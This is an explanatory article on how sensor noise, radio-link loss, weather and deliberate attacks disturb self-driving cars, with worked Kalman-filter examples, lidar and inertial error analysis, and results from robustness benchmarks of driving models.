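# Sensor noise, communication interference and security attacks as disturbances to self-driving cars

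## How a self-driving car senses, communicates and steers, and what disturbs it

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no human input. Cameras, lasers, radar and satellite receivers supply data, and software called the controller turns the data into commands for the brakes and steering. Some of the data arrives in radio messages. Sensor readings can contain random errors, messages can fail to arrive, and an attacker can forge either. These problems are all disturbances, as are wind gusts and ice. A disturbance is any influence on the car's measurements, messages or motion that the controller did not command.

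### From the sensors to the brakes

A self-driving car can sense its surroundings with cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors. A camera captures colour and fine detail but measures distance only indirectly. Lidar measures the distance to each point its laser pulses hit by timing their reflections. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly and works better in rain. Ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers time reflected sound over a few metres and are used mostly for parking.

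Two more instruments measure the car's own position and motion. A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) receiver, such as a GPS receiver, computes the car's position from the timing of satellite signals. An inertial unit uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure changes in speed and direction. It needs no outside signal, so it can keep updating the position estimate in a tunnel, though its error grows the longer it runs without outside correction.

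The sensors overlap by design. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, says its sixth-generation system has lidar, radar, 17-megapixel cameras with built-in cleaning, and outside microphones that can often locate a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Lidar and radar back up the cameras when rain or grime limits the view, and short-range lidar accurately measures the distance to objects the cameras show. This description comes from the manufacturer and doesn't include failure rates.

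Software then processes the sensor data in stages. Detection finds objects in the raw data and labels them, for example as a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. Localisation works out where the car is on its map. Tracking links each detection to earlier ones of the same object and estimates its speed. Prediction estimates how the object will move over the next few seconds, planning chooses the car's path and speed, and a last stage converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. During these stages, sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate, often with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each source by its expected error.

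The car then repeats the whole process. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a system built at Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology, that makes a new decision every 100 milliseconds. Each decision is based on a path reaching perhaps ten seconds ahead. At 50 km/h, the car moves 1.4 metres between decisions.

Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that the usual summary of a self-driving car, "sense, plan, act", hides parts an attacker can use. One is the middleware, the software that carries sensor data to the car's programs and sets which program runs first. Some of those programs have hard deadlines, meaning that a late result can be catastrophic even if it is correct. The stages are also less separate than they used to be. Large neural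 networks that run from sensor data to driving commands are now so common that *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, treats them as a requirement for entering the industry. Such a network still has to locate pedestrians, but when it fails, engineers may have no intermediate output to check for the error.

### The radio links

V2X covers radio messages between a vehicle and anything else. Other cars can use it to send their position and speed. Its roadside part, V2I, can carry the state of a traffic light or a warning of road works. The cellular link uses the ordinary mobile phone network for ride requests, map and software updates, and contact with remote staff. Bluetooth connects phones and, in some cars, a digital key. GNSS is also a radio link, but the car only receives signals. These come from satellites some 20,000 km away and are very weak on arrival.

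Losing one of these links can interrupt a passenger's music or leave the car without a position fix. The cellular link is important for a driverless car because remote staff cannot help if it is down. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in December 2026, Elon Musk said that the company's Cybercabs get stuck and that staff drive them remotely, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news digest.

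### Who takes over when the car cannot cope

SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). For disturbances, the important difference is between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a human watches the road. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, call the driver the fail-safe up to and including Level 3. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, usually a mapped part of a city, and must provide its own fallback, such as slowing down or stopping somewhere safe.

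A blinded camera is therefore a much harder problem in an empty car than in one with an attentive driver, where it is only a nuisance. Stopping the car can also cause problems. Huxiu's article describes a power cut in San Francisco during which so many Waymo cars stalled that they brought traffic to a standstill.

Driverless fleets are now large enough for such events to matter. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The company operates in 15 US cities and sells over 500,000 rides a week, by Huxiu's count. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla had 319 Cybercabs registered in Texas in early October. In China, Pony AI reported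 a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis in a stock exchange filing (2026, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*). Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October, according to the company's results (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

The safety record of these fleets is good so far. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Huxiu's article also cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covering about 50 million miles, with 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. These figures count crashes from every cause, so they suggest that everyday noise and signal loss are reasonably well controlled. They are weak evidence about disturbances that almost never occur in ordinary traffic, especially deliberate attacks. Mileage is also a poor way to measure how often rare events happen. Shalev-Shwartz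 and colleagues calculated that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take around 30 billion miles, more than a hundred times Waymo's total, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count.

### A model of one measurement

Let $k$ number the readings of some sensor in order. A simple model of a single reading is

$$y_k = x_k + v_k + a_k \ \text{ if } \gamma_k = 1, \qquad \text{no reading if } \gamma_k = 0.$$

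Here $x_k$ is the true value, such as the real gap to the car in front, and $y_k$ is the value the software receives. The noise $v_k$ is random measurement error. The term $a_k$ is whatever an attacker has added, and it is zero when there is no attack. The variable $\gamma_k$ (gamma) is 1 if the data arrived in time to be used and 0 if not.

If the true gap is 30 metres and noise adds 0.1 metres, the software receives a reading of 30.1 metres. If an attacker's forged signal also subtracts 10 metres, the software receives 20.1. If the reading goes missing, the software receives no value, and a program that mistook this for a gap of zero metres would brake hard.

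Engineers can measure the typical spread of noise in advance. Noise may also contain a bias, an error that keeps the same sign over many readings, for example because a knock left the sensor slightly crooked. Averaging reduces the random part of the noise but not the bias. The attack term $a_k$ has a separate symbol mainly because the attacker chooses it, so engineers can't measure its typical spread in advance.

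Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of faults in machines that join software to physical motion, uses a more general version. There the reading is any function of truth and disturbance, $y_k = h(x_k, v_k)$, and a second equation describes how the world moves on:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

Here $u_k$ is the command to the brakes and steering, and $w_k$ is a disturbance to the motion itself, such as the ice or the gust. The software estimates $x_k$ from the readings and computes $u_k$ from that estimate, so a wrong reading can change where the car actually is a moment later. Bulusu distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a deviation in a signal, and an error is the resulting deviation in the car's estimate of its situation. Many faults never lead to a failure, which is an error that has grown until it breaks a safety requirement.

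### Chance, the channel and the adversary

Disturbances fall into three groups by cause. Some happen by chance, through electronic noise, glare, fog, dirt or wear. Others arise in the communication channel, when a building blocks a radio link, equipment breaks, or too many senders crowd the same frequencies. The rest are attacks, in which someone jams a signal (blocks it deliberately), spoofs it (sends a forgery that the receiver accepts as real), or alters the scene in front of the sensors.

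The cause of a disturbance matters, even though the software receives only $y_k$ or nothing, because it affects what is likely to happen next. A chance error in a distance reading is usually small and has no tendency to occur at the worst moment. Channel failures tend to come in runs, since whatever blocked one message probably blocks the following ones. An adversary can choose the timing, direction and size of the error, and can change method when a defence appears.

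Some disturbances do not fit neatly into one family. Suppose a van driver uses a jammer to hide from an employer's tracking device, and a self-driving car in the next lane loses its satellite position. This is jamming because the interference is deliberate, but the driver did not aim it at the car. The effect on the car's software is similar to driving through a tunnel, so a car that handles tunnels well should mostly handle this too. Interference can also be accidental, as when two lidars face each other across a junction and one registers the other's pulses as false echoes.

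Attacks are even harder to tell apart from ordinary noise when they are disguised. Bulusu notes that attackers have injected errors shaped to look statistically like the noise a filter expects. More generally, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* that one symptom can have several sources, and that sensor data alone is often not enough to identify which. An engineer may be able to identify the source weeks after an incident, using logs and witnesses, but the car has only a fraction of a second.

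### Four ways to get the scene wrong

The sum $x_k + v_k + a_k$ suits quantities like distance and speed. It does not describe a pedestrian whom the detector never reported. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of error in what the sensing system reports to the planner:

- a missed object, or false negative;
- a ghost object, or false positive, where the system reports something that is not there;
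- a wrong measurement, where the object is real but its position or speed is off;
- a wrong meaning, where the system finds the object and misreads it, for instance taking a red light for green.

Each of these can come from any of the three families.

| Error | By chance | Through the channel | By an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Low sun blinds a camera | A warning about a hidden car never arrives | Patterned clothing defeats a pedestrian detector |
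| Ghost object | A stray reflection | An old message places a car where it no longer is | Laser light adds false points to a lidar's picture |
| Wrong measurement | Noise in a radar distance | A position report arrives late | A forged satellite signal shifts the car's position |
| Wrong meaning | Glare washes out a traffic light | The last signal state received is out of date | A projected pattern changes how software reads a sign |

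Wrong measurements happen all the time, and Mobileye's researchers treat the other three as rarer events whose probability a designer must keep low. They also judge an error by how it affects the driving decision, which seems right. If the system misses a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead but finds it in the next pass, a tenth of a second later, the passengers will not notice. The same miss at ten metres, or one that lasts for twenty passes, could be dangerous. Curran and colleagues complain that researchers who publish attacks often show that they fooled a detector but rarely establish whether the car would have done anything dangerous.

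Mobileye's remedy is redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any one object. Redundancy depends on the subsystems failing independently, but fog degrades cameras and lidar together, and an attacker who knows about both subsystems can try to fool both.

### Three standards for one problem

Industry standards divide these risks by source. According to Zhao and colleagues, ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that remain when everything works as built but the function is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity from a vehicle's first concept to its scrapping.

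When a camera fails to show a pedestrian, the standard that applies depends on the cause. ISO 26262 covers a dead chip. ISO 21448 covers a working camera blinded by low sun. If someone deliberately shone a light into the camera, both ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 apply. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 guarantees little, because a car with flawless electronics can still crash into everything if its decision logic is bad.

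Zhao and colleagues point out that a cyberattack can create risks of the other two types, by making a subsystem fail or by leaving the car unable to cope with its surroundings. The reverse is less common. If an attacker jams the satellite receiver, for example, the car can lose its position fix. Security engineers can make the receiver harder to jam and quicker to raise an alarm, but the people working under ISO 21448 must determine whether the car drives safely without a fix, as they already had to for tunnels.

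## Random measurement error and how filtering reduces it

Even a working sensor in clear weather gives slightly different readings of an unchanging scene. This scatter is the noise $v_k$ in the model above. Engineers usually describe its size by its standard deviation, σ (sigma). If the noise follows the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, about 68% of errors are smaller than one σ and 99.7% are smaller than three.

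### Where the error comes from

A camera pixel counts photons during the exposure, and photons arrive at random. The count follows a Poisson distribution, as *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (2025) explains, so its variance (the square of σ) equals its average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average has a σ of 100, or 1% of the average. In a dark scene it might collect 100, so σ is 10, or 10%. The electronics also add read noise when they turn the collected charge into a number. Read noise hardly matters in daylight, but in very dark scenes it can be about as large as the signal.

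In lidar, the main random error is in the timing. The distance is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\tau,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $\tau$ is the time the pulse takes to go out and back. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 1 nanosecond is a distance error of 15 cm. Most car lidars record the moment when the voltage from the detector crosses a threshold, according to Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*. Reflected sunlight, the detector and the circuit all make that voltage fluctuate, which moves the crossing slightly earlier or later. A weak echo rises more slowly, so the same fluctuation moves its crossing further.

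Hesai's *ATX User Manual* (2026), for an automotive lidar, lists a precision of 3 cm (one standard deviation), equivalent to 0.2 nanoseconds of the light's round-trip time. Precision gets worse with distance and sunlight. *A 320x240 SPAD dToF Flash LiDAR sensor combining TDC and multi-time-gating* (2026) reports tests of a chip for flash lidar, which lights the whole scene at once. The error stayed below 4.7 cm up to 73 metres indoors. Outdoors in bright sun, it was up to 16.6 cm at 62.8 metres, and the largest error was 27.4 cm, at 108 metres.

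Noise can also trigger the detector when there is no echo. Guo sets the threshold at five times the σ of the background noise, so the chance of a false trigger is less than 3 in 10 million at each comparison. The receiver makes about 400 comparisons while it waits for one echo. At the ATX's rate of 1.74 million points a second, that would produce about 200 false points a second. Isolated false points are easy to discard, since a real car returns many neighbouring points at similar distances. A higher threshold would reduce their number but also shorten the lidar's range, because faint echoes from distant objects would fall below the threshold.

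Radar measures distance well but direction poorly. Its distance resolution is $c/2B$, where $B$ is the range of frequencies it sweeps, so a 1 GHz sweep can separate objects 15 cm apart. Its beam width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna width. For a 77 GHz car radar with a 10 cm antenna, that is about 2.2 degrees, or nearly 6 metres across at 150 metres. Radar can locate a single object more precisely than this, but it is poor at separating two that are side by side.

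An error in direction can matter more than a larger one in distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking firmly at once if the vehicle is in its lane and there is no time to change lanes, but it does not need to brake firmly if the vehicle is on the roadside. These two positions may be only 5 metres apart, about 3% of the distance to the vehicle.

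Inertial units have noise too, but their bias causes more trouble. Cheap ones use MEMS sensors, tiny mechanical structures on a chip. A MEMS gyroscope's reading is the true turning rate plus a bias plus random noise. *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026) attributes the bias to imperfect calibration, temperature changes and effects at switch-on. The bias drifts slowly and unpredictably, so engineers cannot correct for it by measuring it just once.

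### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose a sensor takes $n$ readings of a fixed distance, with independent errors that each have standard deviation σ. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of the readings has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

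Four readings halve the error, and a hundred reduce it to a tenth.

This fails when the errors have a common cause. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. With σ at 0.5 metres and a correlation of 0.1, averaging a hundred readings gives an error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.05 metres if the readings were independent, and more readings can't bring it below 0.16 metres.

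The ATX shows the difference. At its listed resolution, the back of a car 30 metres away would return around 1,200 points. If their errors were independent, averaging the readings would reduce the 3 cm scatter to less than a millimetre. But Hesai also lists an accuracy of ±5 cm, and in data sheets "accuracy" normally covers the offset that all the readings share, which averaging doesn't reduce.

Redundant sensors have the same limitation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye propose three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each one misses a danger with probability $p$, the majority misses it with probability at most $3cp^2$, where $c$ is 1 for independent errors and larger if the subsystems tend to fail together. With $p$ at one in 100,000 and $c$ at 1, the bound is 3 in 10 billion. They argue that $c$ should be small because different sensors make different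 mistakes, but they do not measure $c$.

### A Kalman filter for the gap to the car ahead

A plain average tracks the gap to a moving car poorly because old readings go out of date. A Kalman filter gives more weight to recent readings and calculates how much more.

In this example, a sensor measures the gap every 0.1 seconds with a noise σ of 0.5 metres, so the noise variance is $R = 0.25$ m². Between readings, the gap also changes by an unknown amount with a σ of 0.1 metres, so the variance of that change is $Q = 0.01$ m². The filter stores an estimate of the gap, $\hat{x}$, and the variance of the estimate's error, $P$. It performs four steps at each reading $y_k$, where a minus sign marks values from before the reading.

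1. **Predict.** In this simplest version the predicted gap is the last estimate, $\hat{x}_k^- = \hat{x}_{k-1}$. The uncertainty grows, because the cars have moved: $P_k^- = P_{k-1} + Q$.
2. **Compute the innovation.** This is the difference between the reading and the prediction, $\nu_k = y_k - \hat{x}_k^-$. Its variance is $S_k = P_k^- + R$, since both the prediction and the reading contain errors.
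3. **Weight.** The gain is $K_k = P_k^- / S_k$, a number between 0 and 1.
4. **Update.** The new estimate is $\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^- + K_k \nu_k$, and its variance is $P_k = (1 - K_k)P_k^-$.

The formula for the gain $K$ comes from minimising the variance of the error after the update. That error is $(1-K)$ times the prediction error plus $K$ times the measurement error. The two errors are independent, so the variance is $(1-K)^2P^- + K^2R$, which is smallest when $K = P^-/(P^- + R)$.

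Suppose the first reading is 30.4 metres and the second is 29.7. With only one reading behind it, the prediction is 30.4 metres with a variance of 0.26. The innovation is −0.7, the gain is 0.26/0.51 = 0.51, and the new estimate is 30.04 metres. As readings accumulate, the estimate improves and each new reading counts for less:

| Reading | Error before the reading (σ) | Gain | Error after the reading (σ) |
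|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.51 m | 0.51 | 0.36 m |
| 3rd | 0.37 m | 0.35 | 0.30 m |
| 4th | 0.31 m | 0.28 | 0.27 m |
| 11th | 0.24 m | 0.19 | 0.22 m |
| Long run | 0.24 m | 0.18 | 0.21 m |

The long-run values follow from requiring that the variance stop changing. Write $p$ for the steady value of $P^-$. The update reduces it to $pR/(p+R)$ and the next prediction adds $Q$, which must bring it back to $p$:

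$$p = \frac{pR}{p+R} + Q \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^2 - Qp - QR = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{Q + \sqrt{Q^2 + 4QR}}{2} = 0.0552.$$

The steady gain is therefore $0.0552/(0.0552 + 0.25) = 0.181$. The remaining variance is $KR = 0.0452$ m², a standard deviation of 0.21 metres.

That is less than half the error of a single reading, and about as good as averaging five or six readings of a constant gap. But filtering adds delay, so if the gap suddenly changes by a metre, the estimate takes about half a second to cover two thirds of the change. A larger $Q$ would make the filter respond faster but let more noise through.

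### Rejecting implausible readings

The filter can also use the innovation to detect bad readings. In the example, the innovation has a long-run σ of $\sqrt{0.0552 + 0.25} = 0.55$ metres. If the noise isGaussian, only one good reading in a thousand differs from the prediction by more than 3.29σ, or 1.8 metres, so the filter can ignore any reading that does. It would ignore a stray reflection at 22 metres when the prediction is 30. It would also discard a good reading about every 100 seconds, which is harmless.

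When the test covers several quantities at once, it uses the combined statistic $d^2 = \nu^\top S^{-1}\nu$, which for a single quantity is just $\nu^2/S$. *FusionCore* (2026) describes robot navigation software that applies this test to every measurement. For a satellite position in three dimensions, the limit is 16.27, which again passes 99.9% of good readings. In a trial where the position reading jumped by 500 metres, $d^2$ was 60,505 and the software left its estimate unchanged.

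The test is much weaker against small errors that persist. If a knock to the sensor added 1.5 metres to every reading, most readings would still pass, and each one would pull the estimate further in the same direction. Within about two seconds, the estimate would be wrong by almost the full 1.5 metres and the innovations would look normal again.

### Why speed and acceleration are noisier than position

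A car needs to know how fast the gap is closing as well as how large it is. The obvious method is to subtract one reading from the next and divide by the time between them, but this amplifies the noise. With independent errors of 0.5 metres and readings 0.1 seconds apart, the error in speed is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 0.5}{0.1} \approx 7 \text{ metres per second}.$$

Calculating acceleration requires three position readings and division by the square of the time step. The resulting error is $\sqrt{6}\times 0.5/0.01$, or about 122 metres per second squared, which makes the estimate useless. Even with 3 cm noise, the error would be about 7 metres per second squared, close to the deceleration of an emergency stop.

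Measuring more often makes this worse, since halving the interval between readings doubles the speed error and quadruples the acceleration error. Comparing readings a full second apart cuts the speed error from 7 to 0.7 metres per second, but the result is the average speed over the past second, and the car ahead may have started braking since. Practical filters usually estimate position and speed together, and radar's direct speed readings help.

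### How inertial error grows

Inertial navigation adds up acceleration over time to get speed, then adds up speed to get position. This smooths out rapid noise but accumulates bias. A constant acceleration error $b$ produces a speed error of $bt$ after time $t$ and a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$, so doubling the time without correction quadruples the position error.

Gravity makes this much worse. An accelerometer cannot distinguish gravity from a change in speed, so the software must subtract gravity using its estimate of the car's tilt. If that estimate is wrong by one degree, 0.17 metres per second squared of gravity remains as false forward acceleration. The estimated position is then wrong by about 9 metres after 10 seconds and 300 metres after a minute.

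Nemec, Versano and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Inertial Navigation in Challenging Environments*, measured the drift over 11 drives in a Skoda Roomster with low-cost sensors. The drives averaged 475 metres and 139 seconds. Integrating the readings from a unit on the car's body gave an average position error of 9.2 kilometres, nearly twenty times the distance driven. They attribute this mainly to the sensors' unstable bias and noise, but by the formulas above, the listed figures for these would account for only a few hundred metres. Much of the rest probably came from errors in the starting tilt or from bias at switch-on.

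Calculating the car's movement from the rotation of two wheels reduced the average error to 93 metres, because speed has to be added up only once to get position. Combining the wheel sensors with the body sensor in a set of Kalman filters reduced the error to 11.4 metres, or 2.4% of the distance. This method assumes that the wheels don't slip, so Nemec and colleagues expect it to do worse on ice or mud.

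### What noise costs, and when the noise model is wrong

In a well-designed car, ordinary noise mostly affects comfort and how much spare distance the car needs. In the worked example, the planner could add three standard deviations, 0.64 metres, to its following distance, which passengers would hardly notice. Without the filter, it would need to add 1.5 metres, and the brakes might respond to changes in speed that never happened. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that a car that drives comfortably stays well clear of unsafe distances, so reasonable measurement errors rarely become dangerous. Their design tolerates distance errors of 10%, or 15 metres at 150 metres, far more than the lidar errors above.

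All of this depends on $R$ and $Q$ being about right. Suppose spray triples the sensor's noise to 1.5 metres while the filter's settings stay the same. Without an innovation test, the real error rises to 0.49 metres, but the filter still computes 0.21. The error should exceed the 0.64-metre margin about once in 370 readings, but now does so about once in five. With the test, the filter would discard about a quarter of the readings, even though the sensor still provides useful information.

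An unrealistic $Q$ can be more dangerous. The example assumes that the gap changes by about 0.1 metres between readings. If the car ahead brakes and the gap starts closing at 5 metres per second, it changes by 0.5 metres between readings. The estimate falls behind, and by the sixth reading even a perfect measurement is more than 1.8 metres from the prediction. The test rejects that reading, so the estimate stays where it is while the gap keeps shrinking, and every later reading fails too. A second later the filter would overstate the gap by more than 6 metres. Practical filters therefore include the closing speed in the prediction and restart after a run of rejections.

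Real noise also produces extreme errors more often than a Gaussian distribution would. Hanani and Kipnis (2026), in *Robust Extended Kalman Filter for Land Navigation Using Massive Array of MEMS*, found this in an array of about 150 cheap gyroscopes. They drove the array through the desert and withheld satellite data from the filter for part of each drive. When they averaged all the gyroscopes, the typical heading error was 10.0 degrees on the smoother drive and 55.1 on a rough, unpaved road. They then tracked each gyroscope's offset from the group, discarded the highest and lowest fifth of the corrected readings, and averaged the rest. The errors fell to 3.9 and 9.4 degrees. An error of 9.4 degrees still puts a car 16 metres to one side after 100 metres. Comparing the gyroscopes also cannot reveal a drift that they all share.

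A filter can also adjust its own noise settings. In *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), the software compares the recent average of $d^2$ with its theoretical value and rescales $Q$ and $R$ when the two diverge. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that the noise appears smaller than it is if the average includes only readings that passed the innovation test, because the test removes the largest innovations. By Or's formula, the estimated variance is about 1% too low when the test passes 99.9% of good readings, and 24% too low when it passes 95%. The filter may then reduce its noise settings, which narrows the test and makes it reject more good readings.

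## Glare, fog, rain and dirt

A Kalman filter reduces noise because each reading's error is mostly independent of the one before, but errors caused by weather and dirt persist, so averaging successive readings barely reduces them. Low sun can dazzle a camera for as long as the road points towards it, a fog bank may take a minute to drive through, and mud stays on a lens until something removes it.

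Bad weather also affects thousands of neighbouring pixels or laser points at once, so software cannot discard them as isolated outliers. The car often misses an object rather than misjudging its distance. The innovation test cannot detect a missed object, because there is no reading to compare with the prediction.

Several sensors can also fail together. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000 over a year, and all the misses happen in fog, which covers 1% of the driving. Each sensor then misses one object in ten in fog. Even if the two fail independently within the fog, both miss the same object one time in 100 there, or one time in 10,000 over the year. Multiplying the yearly rates would wrongly give an estimate of one in a million.

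### What happens to each sensor

A camera pixel can hold only a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, it gives its maximum value no matter how much more light arrives. This effect, called saturation, can make a white lorry look the same as the bright sky behind it. A shorter exposure recovers the bright areas but loses detail in the shadows, so many car cameras combine long and short exposures. Even then, sunlight that scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen spreads a haze over other parts of the picture.

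Fog reduces contrast. Its droplets scatter an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it. In the standard model, the brightness that reaches the camera from an object at distance $d$ is

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $J$ is the object's own brightness, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $\beta$ describes how dense the fog is. The second term is the same for everything at the same distance, so the difference between an object and its surroundings shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes $\beta$ about 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 100 metres, a car that would differ from its surroundings by 40 brightness levels out of 256 differs by only 9 at 50 metres and by 2 at 100 metres.

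A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice. The strength of its echo from a large surface at distance $R$ is proportional to $e^{-2\beta R}/R^2$. In the same fog, a lidar that can just detect a surface at 200 metres in clear air would detect it at only about 48 metres. The droplets also reflect some of the pulse straight back (backscatter), and in thick fog or spray this can look like a solid object just ahead of the car. Many lidars record several echoes from each pulse because the last one may come from a real surface behind the droplets.

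Radar works much better in these conditions. The waves of a 77 GHz car radar are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog and dust almost unaffected. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves, so they weaken the signal more. In heavy rain, it loses roughly 10 decibels per kilometre, or a little over a third of its energy on the way to a car 100 metres ahead and back. Wet snow on the radar's cover can be a bigger problem. Radar also produces a coarse picture in any weather.

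Dirt and water on a lens are too close to be in focus. Mud blurs into a dark patch, while a water drop bends light and distorts the scene behind it. Wipers and washers can clear the outside, but they cannot reach condensation between the lens and its outer cover, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes in a Tesla camera.

### Tests with artificial bad weather

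Researchers cannot control the density of real fog, so they usually add fog to recorded drives with software. In a 2023 benchmark, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues applied 27 kinds of corruption to camera and lidar data and measured how well software detected objects in three dimensions. Detectors that used only cameras were very vulnerable to corrupted images, and those that combined cameras with lidar held up better. More recent benchmarks evaluate the path the software plans, which affects driving more directly than object detection does.

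In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) simulated darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur, each at three severities. Each type covers 250 scenes and 5,689 frames. For every condition except darkness, which does not affect lidar, they changed the lidar data to match, for example by deleting points or adding false ones. They tested older driving systems without language and systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together.

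Vision-language models sometimes produce no usable path at all. Ordinary scores leave those cases out, which flatters the model. Liao and colleagues instead use

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average error with corruption}}{\text{average error without}} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{invalid outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}\right).$$

If corruption raises the average error by 20% and makes 10% of the outputs invalid, the score is 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. The vision-language systems withstood most of the sensor corruptions better than the older ones, but the researchers still consider them not robust enough, partly because existing systems use only images and text.

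In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters that plans 6.4 seconds of driving as 64 points and writes a short explanation of its plan. They ran it on 1,996 recorded drives, with and without eight changes to the camera images, and measured the average distance between the planned path and the path the car took.

| Change to the images | Average path error | Explanations that changed |
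|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – |
| Light haze (about 500 m visibility) | 2.06 m | 16.9% |
| Dense fog (about 100 m visibility) | 2.09 m | 33.8% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% |
| Strongest pixel noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% |

Dense fog added only 9 centimetres to the average error. But the model also receives the car's recent motion, which is probably enough to plan a reasonable path on many ordinary drives, so the average can hide a few drives in which the model missed something important. The planned path moved by about 0.5 metres per point when the explanation stayed the same, and by about 2.7 metres per point when it changed. The explanation might, for example, switch from keeping a distance from the car ahead to keeping the lane because the road is clear.

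The simulated glare was also mild. It made the whole image 1.6 times brighter, which is not much like having the sun in the lens. Six standard ways of cleaning up the images before the model used them produced no statistically significant improvement.

Performance can also collapse suddenly as conditions get worse. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) tests models on one scene with increasing blur, scoring safe and efficient driving out of 100. A comparison model scored 94.42 on the clear image and 86.37 at a blur radius of 5 pixels, but at 6 pixels its planned path left the drivable area. A second model, DriveBase+, stayed above 91 throughout. The researchers selected the scene by a rule that required this contrast, so the example shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

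Another approach is to give the car information that the weather cannot degrade. *PriorEye* (2026) describes a system that retrieves stored images of the car's location. The system lost less performance than a baseline under five simulated camera corruptions, including fingerprints and handprints on the lens. But stored images can only show the road and buildings, not a car that has stopped in the fog today.

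### Detecting a degraded view

Recognising that the view is bad is a separate task from finding objects. A detector that reports no car ahead gives the same output whether the road is empty or fog is hiding a car. Its confidence scores apply only to the objects it has found, so they don't show whether it has missed any. The car also needs to estimate how far away it could detect another car in the current conditions.

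Software can check for poor visibility by measuring how far ahead it still finds lane markings, or by testing whether it can detect road signs that are on the map. A patch of the image that stays still while the scene moves is probably dirt on the lens, and a cloud of lidar points that stays just in front of the bumper is probably fog or spray.

The car needs this estimate to choose a safe speed. Without it, the car may continue at 110 km/h when visibility drops. Suppose the car can detect a stopped vehicle only from 48 metres away and can slow by 5 metres per second every second on a damp road. If it starts braking half a second after detecting the vehicle, it can stop in time from about 70 km/h. If it relies on a driver who needs two seconds to react, the limit is about 50 km/h.

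Frequent false alarms make warnings less useful. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. If a detector flagged 95% of those minutes and 1% of the others, about 91% of its warnings would be false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. Engineers can require stronger evidence before the car gives a warning, but then some warnings come late or not at all.

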